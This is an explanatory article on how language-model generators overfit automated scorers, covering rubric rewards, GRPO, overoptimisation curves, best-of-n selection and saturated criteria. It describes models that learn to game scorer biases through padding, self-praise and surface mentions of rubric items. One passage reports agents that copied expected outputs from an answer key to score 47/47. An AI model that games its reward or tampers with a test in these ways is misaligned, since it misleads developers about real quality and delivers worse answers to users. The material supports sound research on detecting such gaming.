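# How text generators overfit automated scorers: saturated criteria, narrow margins and imitated style

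## What does it mean for a text generator to overfit its scorer?

Developers who want a language model to write better often have another program grade its texts, because human grading is slow and expensive. The model that writes is called the generator, and the program that grades is called the scorer. The scorer is usually a second language model with written instructions, and sometimes a model trained on human ratings. A generator overfits its scorer when its scores keep rising for reasons that have little to do with improvements in its texts. Researchers have documented this in machine translation, summarisation and medical question answering, mostly under the names "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation".

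A simple training loop can make a text generator overfit its scorer. The generator receives a prompt, such as a question about a six-week cough, and writes eight answers. The scorer grades each answer on five criteria. A program adds up the marks, keeps the top answer and trains the generator on it. After a few thousand prompts, the updated generator starts a new round. No person reads the answers, so whatever the generator learns about good writing comes from the marks, which can be wrong in consistent ways.

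### How a score acts on the generator

Best-of-n selection is the least invasive way to use a score. The generator writes n answers, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If the scorer overrates a certain kind of answer, readers will see more of that kind, but the generator doesn't change, so its later answers come from the same distribution as before.

Training on the winners removes that limit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which also introduced the reinforcement-learning method explained below, describes the common variants. Rejection sampling fine-tuning filters the generator's answers and trains it further on those that pass. The online version uses answers from the current generator, so each round of training affects the answers used in the next. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser.

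Reinforcement learning can use every answer, good or bad. Each answer gets a number called the advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than expected and negative if it did worse. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *DeepSeekMath* describes all these training methods with one formula. For each token (word fragment) in an answer, the update takes the change to the model that would make that token more likely and multiplies it by a coefficient. The methods differ in where the answers come from, what grades them and how the grade becomes the coefficient. Because the coefficient always depends on the grade, a flaw in the scorer affects the generator whichever method a developer picks.

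*Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on training models from human feedback, notes that reinforcement learning moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Many developers penalize the generator for this distance to keep it near the kind of text on which the scorer is reliable.

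### From five marks to one number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine the marks through a rubric, a weighted checklist that a language model writes separately for each prompt:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $k$ the number of criteria. The weight of criterion $j$ is $w_j$, and $c_j(x,y)$ is 1 if the scorer finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a prompt with seven criteria and one with twenty. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave pitfalls a weight of 0.9 and phrased them positively, as in "the answer avoids misinformation".

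Suppose the rubric for the cough question has two essential criteria, one important, one optional and one pitfall. The weights sum to 3.9. An answer that meets everything except the optional criterion earns 3.6/3.9, or 0.92. An answer that misses only one essential criterion earns 2.9/3.9, or 0.74.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that also allows negative weights for undesirable properties:

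$$r=\frac{\sum_{w_j>0} w_j c_j+\sum_{w_j<0}|w_j|(1-c_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

An answer then gains $|w_j|$ for each bad property that the scorer does not find. The variant that did best in Gunjal and colleagues' tests does not use the formula. Instead, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. This avoids tuning the weights by hand, but the rating does not show how the judge weighed the criteria against each other.

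Their actual loop looks much like the one with the cough. For each of roughly 20,000 medical prompts, the generator (Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model) wrote 16 answers, gpt-4o-mini graded them, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, turned the rewards into an update. Its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

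where $G$ is the number of answers to the prompt, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards of all $G$ answers. In the basic version every token of answer $i$ gets the same $A_i$. An older method, PPO, trains a separate model to estimate what reward to expect; GRPO takes the group's average as the expectation and saves the cost of that model. The price is a need for many answers per prompt, because, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an answer's advantage is entirely a matter of how it compares with its peers. The original GRPO experiments drew 64 per question. A reward of 0.92 pushes an answer's probability up in a weak group and down in a strong one.

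Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap between scores. If seven of the eight cough answers score 0.92 and one, which also meets the optional criterion, scores 1.0, the winner's advantage is the square root of 7, about 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. The advantages are the same if the seven score 0.20 instead. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats this as a bias in the method, because prompts whose rewards vary little get extra weight, and proposes dropping the division. When all eight answers tie, the standard deviation is zero and the normalised advantage is undefined, as *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes for groups in which every answer is correct.

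### The reward surface

Once the scorer and its rubrics are fixed, every possible text has a score (or an average score, if the grading varies), including the vast majority that nobody will ever write. This assignment of scores to texts is the reward surface, which can be pictured as a landscape where each text is a location and its score is the height there. Training moves the generator uphill, using only the scores of the answers it sampled. The scorer's developers have checked the scores of only a few texts, mostly ordinary ones.

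Few researchers had discussed this problem concretely for text when Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues deliberately planted a flaw in a reward model in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022). They treated Sudoku as a writing task in which the generator had to complete a flattened grid from its first part. They trained the reward model on a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. The grids labelled valid included 500 invalid ones that all ended in the digit 7, and no other grid in the data ended that way.

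The reward model classified 99.3% of unseen test grids correctly, but it also accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7. After reinforcement learning against it, about 85% of the generator's grids ended in 7 and the average reward was above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the grids were valid. A generator that only imitated the positive examples, including their planted errors, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

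A reward model can also have flaws that nobody planted. In the same paper's translation experiment, human experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, presumably because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. The reward model learned to favour ellipses, and the translator came to put them in more than three quarters of its output. Another flaw came from a gap in the data. A summariser's reward model had never seen a summary shorter than seven tokens, and after training, over 90% of the summariser's outputs were two tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues used small specialised models, so their results are little guide to how quickly a current language model would go the same way. They do show why a scorer's accuracy on a test set is weak evidence that it will stay accurate during training. The test set samples texts as they were before training, and training changes which texts the generator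 produces.

### Quality, bias and noise

A simple equation separates what can go wrong. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as

$$J(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+B(y)+\varepsilon$$

The first term is the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $B(y)$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a bonus for length, flattery or self-praise. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is noise, the part of the mark that varies by chance.

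The loop is meant to improve quality. A feature that makes answers better wins more often, so the generator produces more of it. The scorer's biases spread the same way. Suppose one answer in ten ends with a sentence praising its own thoroughness, the scorer gives that sentence a small bonus, and the eight answers otherwise tie. The chance that at least one of the eight contains the sentence is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%, so 57% of the winners contain it. If training makes the generator reproduce the winners' habits exactly, 57% of the next round's answers contain the sentence, and so do more than 99% of that round's winners. The size of the bonus doesn't matter here, because any bonus breaks a tie. Real training moves in smaller steps and real candidates seldom tie on everything else, so the sentence would spread more slowly, but in the same direction.

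Random scoring errors have a different effect. If the same bonus goes to answers at random, it still decides which answer wins, and the winner's score still tends to overstate its quality. But the winner contains the self-praising sentence one time in ten, the same rate as among all the answers, so the next round starts with that rate unchanged. With few prompts, a feature may become more or less common by chance, but random errors don't push it steadily in either direction.

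For pass-or-fail marks, a simple formula gives the damage from noise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic verifiers, writes $\rho^+$ for the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^-$ for the share of right answers that fail. If errors depend only on whether the answer is right, a right answer passes with probability $1-\rho^-$ and a wrong one with probability $\rho^+$. The difference, $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, is the fraction of the signal that remains after GRPO subtracts the group's average. With 20% false passes and 10% false fails, that fraction is 0.7, and training still favours right answers. The formula doesn't cover errors that depend on the answer's format or on a keyword, which the generator can learn to trigger. In the experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), such systematic errors could slow training, stall it or make it collapse, depending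 on their type, so a scorer's overall error rate is a poor guide to the outcome.

A generator also has to find a bias before it can exploit it. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding known biases to a judge's scores. A second judge added 0.5 whenever an answer showed one chosen feature, which was either certain words, a blessing, explicit self-praise or a fixed output format. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with each of the four biases on a dataset of general instructions and on one of medical conversations. The generator learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two (blessings in general instructions and the fixed format in medical answers), the feature was too rare for the generator to produce it by chance in time.

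A weakness of the equation is that nobody observes $r_{\text{true}}$. These experiments use the judge's score without the added bonus instead, and that judge surely has biases of its own. The term $B$ also combines two faults that Mahmoud and colleagues separate. A scorer can credit a criterion that the answer fails, as when the rubric asks for two things and the answer supplies one. Or the scorer can apply the rubric correctly while the rubric omits something important, such as a penalty for padding. A more accurate scorer helps with only the first fault.

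### Why fresh prompts can look fine

Ordinary overfitting means that a model has memorised its training examples. The standard test is to try the model on new examples and look for a drop in its results. Lambert points out that this test assumes both results measure the same thing on different data. When a generator has overfitted its scorer, the measure itself is off by about the same amount on new examples as on old ones. The sentence of self-praise that raises the score on the cough question also raises it on a question about knee pain that the generator has never seen.

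In a hypothetical example, the average answer before training has a quality of 0.60 and the scorer's bias adds 0.05, for a score of 0.65. After training, quality falls to 0.58 but bias adds 0.27, for a score of 0.85. Answers to new prompts also score about 0.85 with the same scorer. A developer who compares scores on old and new prompts therefore finds no gap and concludes that the generator improved by 0.20, when its quality fell by 0.02. Scoring answers to ten thousand more new prompts would make the estimate of the inflated score more precise but would not remove the bias.

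Mahmoud and colleagues observed this in practice: a weak scorer's marks kept rising on test prompts after those of a stronger panel had levelled off. Detecting the problem requires a second scorer with different faults. *SAGA* (2026), a project on language models for Nordic languages, grades the same held-out prompts with the grammar parser that supplied the reward and with a parser trained on other data, and treats a gap above 0.20 as a sign of gaming.

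Scorers can also overfit in the ordinary sense. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own instructions, the developers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. New cases revealed the overfitting in this study because people had labeled them, and their labels did not contain the judge's errors.

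The same study contains a clear example of tampering, which is a different problem. Some of its agents had tools that let them find the answer key, and they scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis test by copying the expected output from it. Without tools, the same skill scored 68.1%. Cutting off access to the key prevents this, but it would not prevent another failure in the study. In that case, a rewrite that added nothing of substance and broke no rule raised the score because its wording suited the judge.

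### What to call it

"Reward-surface overfitting" is a descriptive label for this problem, not an established term. Strictly speaking, it is slightly inaccurate, since Lambert would say that "overfitting" is the wrong word when the metric is at fault. The label makes sense if one thinks of the generator as fitting the scorer.

"Reward hacking" is the common name, but Pang and colleagues wrote "reward gaming" instead because the common name also covers tampering with the reward. Wang and colleagues define hacking as a rise in the bias term while true quality stays flat or falls. Lambert uses "over-optimisation" for a pattern in which quality first improves, then declines, while the proxy score (the score used in training) keeps rising. Neither definition covers a run in which quality rises slowly but bias supplies most of the gain in score. Such a run still misleads anyone who reads the score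 as a measure of progress, so the descriptive label includes it.

Goodhart's law underlies all of these. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is rather vague as a prediction, because it doesn't specify how far a measure can be optimized before it fails. Pang and colleagues cite a result by Joar Skalse and colleagues that, outside trivial cases, there is always some change to the generator that raises a proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The result doesn't establish whether training will find that change, so one has to measure that for each scorer and generator.

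## Can scores keep rising while the text gets worse?

Scores can keep rising while the text gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), researchers at OpenAI, tracked the full course of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using models of the GPT-3 generation. They needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher score counted as the better one. The researchers then trained smaller scorers, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.

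They then optimised a generator against one small scorer at a time, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large model. Because this setup defines quality as the large model's score, the small scorer is wrong wherever the two diverge.

### The shape of the curve

The small scorer's marks kept climbing. The reference score from the large model climbed too at first, then levelled off and fell. Two formulas fit it well, one for each way of using the score:

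$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}}-\beta_{\text{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$R$ is the gain in reference score over the starting generator, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the starting one. $\alpha$ determines how fast the gain grows, and $\beta$ determines how fast the scorer's errors reduce it. The second formula probably fails at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

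For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (By the formula, $\alpha/2\beta$ is the distance at which the maximum occurs, though a caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) The gain then falls symmetrically, reaching zero at twice the peak distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

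For best-of-n, $d$ depends only on n. Let $u$ be the share of the generator's answers that score below a given answer. Keeping the best of n makes that answer $n\,u^{n-1}$ times as likely to reach the reader. With n = 16, an answer at the very top becomes 16 times as likely and a middling one about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

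For n = 4 that is 1.386 − 0.750 = 0.636, so $d$ is 0.80. For n = 16 it is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835, so $d$ is 1.35.

The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats the formula as an upper bound that is exact only under some assumptions. With a coarse scorer, the true divergence can be well below this bound. If every candidate gets the same score and the program picks one at random, the divergence is zero because selection doesn't change the distribution of answers.

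Suppose, for illustration, that a scorer's errors put the peak at n = 16. The best-of-n curve then gives these values:

| Candidates | KL divergence | $d$ | Gain in reference score, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 83% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 100% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 90% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 37% |

The gain would reach zero near n = 4,200. In this example, drawing four candidates already gives most of the benefit, and drawing four times the best number reduces the gain less than drawing a quarter of it.

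Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula still fitted. That is a better test than most fitted curves get. The small scorer's own scores rose roughly in line with $d$, but the researchers found no formula that fitted these scores closely enough to extrapolate.

Results for single prompts are much more erratic than the averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the small scorer rated "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. Out of 100, it rated a sentence about a tornado highest, and the reference score dropped from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top answer was a definition of a pothole, which the reference model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would disagree with that last score. The reference model evidently makes mistakes too, and the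 experiment cannot detect them.

### Why noise alone does not explain the fall

If the proxy score were just quality plus independent noise, selection would disappoint but would not backfire. Let quality have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma_q^2$, let the noise average zero with variance $\sigma_z^2$, and let $s$ be the proxy score of the chosen answer. When quality and noise are both normally distributed, the expected quality is

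$$m+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_z^2}\,(s-m)$$

If quality and scorer noise have equal variances, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of quality. This gain can be tiny if the scorer is very noisy, but it is never negative. So if the reference score falls, either something else is causing the drop or the noise doesn't fit the formula's assumptions.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike those the scorer saw in training. For example, longer answers may usually be better among ordinary answers, and a scorer that learns this will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They interpret $\beta$ as a measure of this weakness, and it shrank smoothly as the scorers got larger. More training data also raised the reference score, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

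A bigger generator did not make the problem worse. The 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion one because it started out better, but the gap between its two scores grew by about the same amount, and its reference score peaked at nearly the same divergence. This is only weak evidence about the effect of generator size, since only two sizes were tested.

At any given divergence, runs with the KL penalty that many developers use had higher proxy scores but no measurable improvement in reference scores. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, which developers can do without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. Also, the runs without a penalty still had some restraint, because the reinforcement-learning method, PPO, limits how far each update moves the generator.

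Divergence is also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n for the same progress, perhaps because much of the change was unrelated to the score. When the results were plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher reference score.

### How many candidates are worth drawing?

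Gao's curves describe the turn but don't predict where it will come for a new scorer. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gets a little closer for best-of-n, using questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Going from one candidate to two helps whenever a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. With hundreds of candidates, only the extreme scores matter, and these tend to come from whichever group, right or wrong, has the more variable scores.

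So a scorer can favour right answers on average and still pick wrong ones when n is large. Suppose right answers have mean score $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, wrong ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$, and both follow normal distributions. If $\mu_c>\mu_w$ but $\sigma_w>\sigma_c$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

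If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, $n^\star$ is about 260. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25 instead, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. Because a small error in estimating the standard deviations can change $n^\star$ more than tenfold, the formula is more useful for explaining why the turn happens than for predicting at what $n$ it happens.

Yano and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 stored answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem and a generator. Right answers had the higher mean score, but wrong answers often had the larger variance, and under those conditions drawing more candidates can reduce accuracy. They also built a stopping rule that needs no answer key. It fits two bell curves to the scores so far, assumes the one with the higher mean represents the right answers, and stops drawing candidates once their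 number passes the estimated $n^\star$. With the reward model most prone to the problem, the rule improved accuracy on the datasets where extra candidates did harm. It would misidentify the right answers if the scorer gave wrong answers the higher average, and nobody has yet extended the analysis to open-ended writing, where answers are not simply right or wrong.

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, reach a similar conclusion from a model without right and wrong answers. Their generator draws numerical predictions, and the judge scores each one by its closeness to a target. If the target is near the truth, more draws always reduce the error. If it is far enough from the truth, the error falls and then rises as the number of draws grows. In their conference slides, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) state more generally that selecting too aggressively can do harm when the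 worse answers tend to have scores far from the average, which includes the case of wrong answers with a wide spread of scores.

They found the same shape when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics questions and a small Mistral model scored the answers, but they claim only qualitative agreement with the theory. Giving high-scoring candidates a better chance of selection, instead of always taking the top one, also helped in both the theory and the experiment. Aminian and colleagues also find that this softer selection limits the damage, especially when the scorer is poor.

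Best-of-n can still be a good method. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge it by win rate, meaning how often its answer beats an ordinary answer from the same generator. They prove that if n is well chosen and the scorer agrees with true quality on most pairs of ordinary answers, no other way of sampling and scoring does fundamentally better. But a large n can produce bad results even when the scorer is rarely wrong. Suppose one answer in a thousand is terrible but outscores everything else, and the scorer is otherwise perfect. The scorer then misjudges only 0.2% of random pairs, but best-of-16 returns a terrible answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time.

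Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that limits how strongly selection can favour rare answers, and prove that its performance does not decay as n grows. Choosing n well for the ordinary version requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and a developer with plenty of trustworthy measurements would have less need for the scorer.

### Training against a weak scorer and a strong one

These theories concern selection from a fixed generator. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the experiment for training against rubrics in May 2026, with much newer scorers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. In each domain, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer and one with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and much more expensive. They kept all other training settings the same, including a small KL penalty.

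A reference panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics but had no influence on training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the split described earlier appeared in both domains, and the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores stayed close together.

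To see what training was teaching, the researchers looked only at fresh passes. Every 25 training steps, they took 300 test prompts and listed the criteria that the scorer now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these that all three panel members reject, weighted by importance:

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_{c\in R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c\in P_t} w_c}$$

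Here $P_t$ is the set of new passes at check $t$, $R_t$ is the subset that the whole panel rejects, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$ in its rubric. If ten equally weighted criteria newly pass and the whole panel rejects four, the rate is 40%. A pass that only two of the three panel members reject does not count as rejected, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

| Run | Scorer's agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
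|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

An error rate of 10% is compatible with an exploitation rate of 39% because the first is measured over all criteria and the second only over newly passed ones. By the end of the medical run with the weak scorer, the answers did not meet about two thirds of the newly passed criteria, in the panel's view. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better in the same medical setting. Their exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

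The exploitation rate doesn't measure how much worse the text became. It is a share, so it rises when false passes multiply and also when real improvements run out. By the panel's own rubric scores, the answers in both runs were better at the end than at the start. In the medical run with the weak scorer, these scores rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 350, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science, they rose from 0.302 to a peak of 0.357 and ended at 0.353. Most of the later rise in the training score was false, and in medicine the text got slightly worse during that rise.

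An outside test, HealthBench, showed the same pattern. It is a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, which neither the scorer nor the generator had seen in training. GPT-4.1 did the grading. The generator started at 0.214. With the weak scorer, it reached 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277. (The paper reports the loss as 25% of the gain, but its own figures give about 19%.) With the strong scorer, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and finished at 0.316, keeping almost all of a substantial gain.

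The weak scorer's marks did not show that the text was getting worse, because in every run the training score peaked at or just before the final checkpoint. However, a signal computed from the generator's own word probabilities changed direction early enough to be useful as a warning.

Against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, the panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. Human raters agree with each other about as well on comparable tasks. GPT-OSS-120B did as well as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. A gap of about four points on ordinary medical answers thus accompanied a very different outcome in training. The panel may share some blind spots with the scorers it was checking, since all of them are language models. The expert labels were also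 based on different rubrics and on answers from older models.

Each setting had only one training run, so the published margins of error cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. The 26-point rise in medicine seems reliable enough because it was repeated at three model sizes, but the 12-point rise in science lacks that support.

### What the scorers got wrong

Across the four runs, the scorers credited 53,447 criteria that the whole panel rejected. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each error and a smaller model sort the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common.

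In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer supplied only some of them. For example, a rubric for the cough question might require both a warning about coughing up blood and a date by which to see a doctor, and the scorer passes an answer with only the warning. In 34.6%, the scorer credited something the answer never stated. For example, the answer recommends a chest X-ray without giving the reason the criterion requires, and the scorer infers the reason. The remaining 29.4% were loose matches, as when the criterion names a particular drug and the answer mentions only medication in general.

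GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. The researchers take this as a sign that checking rubrics is hard whichever model does it. That seems plausible, but the categories are broad, and GPT-5.4 was on the panel and also wrote the descriptions, so the similarity may partly reflect how one model describes mistakes.

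All three errors reward a generator for mentioning things briefly. An answer that mentions every topic without fully covering any of them will get false passes of each kind.

### When the scorer is right and the rubric is incomplete

A perfect scorer would eliminate these errors but could still reward worse text. Gao's experiment could not show this because its reference model defined quality. Mahmoud's team could test it by asking the panel to compare answers once with the rubric and once without.

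The judges compared answers from the medical generator trained with the strong scorer against those from the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, there were 304 where the majority chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

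The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change on HealthBench prompts, where the researchers repeated the comparison.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
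| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The judges had no rubric, but they were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as the original's, so these instructions disfavored the kind of answer it had learned to write. Most readers of medical advice would probably share that preference, but with other instructions the 78.4% might be lower. No doctors or patients compared the answers.

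A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they contain. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that came from specific statements the answer had to make. Criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble.

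Under the cough rubric from the previous section, a short, accurate answer that covers only the essentials gets 2.0 for them and 0.9 for avoiding misinformation, so it scores 2.9/3.9, or 0.74. A long answer that covers every topic but contains a false claim loses the 0.9 and scores 3.0/3.9, or 0.77. The answer with the false claim scores higher even though the scorer applied the rubric correctly. Adding a second false claim would not lower its score further.

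Training changed the generator as expected from the weights. The share of content criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria it met on correctness and omissions fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which boilerplate can satisfy. The average length of its output rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more content criteria also tended to produce longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) with more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect had practically no correlation with the number of criteria met, which suggests that the extra errors came mainly from making more claims. These correlations don't establish whether the rubric's balance caused the decline. Nobody retrained the generator with heavier penalties or a limit on length,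 which would test this directly.

On HealthBench prompts, the generator's score rose by almost half but its overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points, which complicates the good news about the strong scorer. The higher score is good evidence that the generator learned to include more of what physicians ask for, but weaker evidence that the answers became better to read, because HealthBench, like the training rubrics, mostly scores content. Its criteria put 76.1% of their weight on content, a smaller share than in the training rubrics.

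A better scorer also reduced this second problem. Without a rubric, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak scorer and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak scorer and 0.31 with the strong one. That last run had the smallest drop, but its answers still won only 37.6% of comparisons with those of the model it started from.

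## What does a generator learn once every candidate passes a criterion?

When every candidate passes a criterion, the generator learns nothing from it. The pass adds the same amount to every score, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score, so the criterion has no effect on training. The generator learns only from the criteria on which the candidates still differ, even if readers care least about those.

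*CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training agents, writes the advantage in a form that makes this easy to see. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(c_{ij}-p_j)}{W\,\sigma}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $i$ passes criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, $p_j$ is the share of the group that passes it, $W$ is the total weight and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer passes, $c_{ij}$ and $p_j$ are both 1 and the term is zero. It is also zero if every answer fails.

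Criteria that every candidate passes are common even before training starts. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, drew groups of answers from two open models on 1,300 prompts. All the answers in a group passed the same 17–26% of the criteria and failed the same 20–33%. About half the weight within each category of criteria therefore had no effect on the training update. The weights people had assigned were practically uncorrelated with how well a criterion separated the answers.

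Criteria that every candidate passes become more common as training goes on. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics, and late in the run it was earning 98% of the available marks.

### Why every answer might pass

Sometimes all the answers pass because they fully meet the criterion. If a criterion requires the answer to the cough question to give a date by which to see a doctor, and all eight answers give a sensible one, the generator has nothing more to learn from that criterion. The criterion is still useful because if a later version of the generator leaves out the date, some answers will fail and training will discourage the omission.

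The scale may also be too coarse at the top. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two strong answers to a question about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye. Both named the right diagnosis, called it an emergency and explained the symptoms, and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one mentioned the urgent scan needed to confirm the diagnosis, but the rubric had no criterion for that.

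The scorer may also pass answers that a stronger one would fail. Yang and colleagues had two judges grade their generator's answers to difficult HealthBench prompts. Late in training, on about 40% of the criteria, the cheap judge that supplied the reward recorded a pass and the stronger judge recorded a fail. That figure comes from test prompts, so we can't use it to determine how much of the 98% on training prompts was false. Some of the disagreement may also arise because the stronger judge is stricter.

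Two checks on a sample of passing answers separate these cases:

| Cause | A stronger scorer applies the same criterion | A careful judge compares two passing answers on that quality |
|---|---|---|
| Real ceiling | Passes them | Finds no consistent difference |
| Coarse scale | Passes them | Consistently prefers one |
| False passes | Fails some of them | Usually prefers the answer that truly passes |

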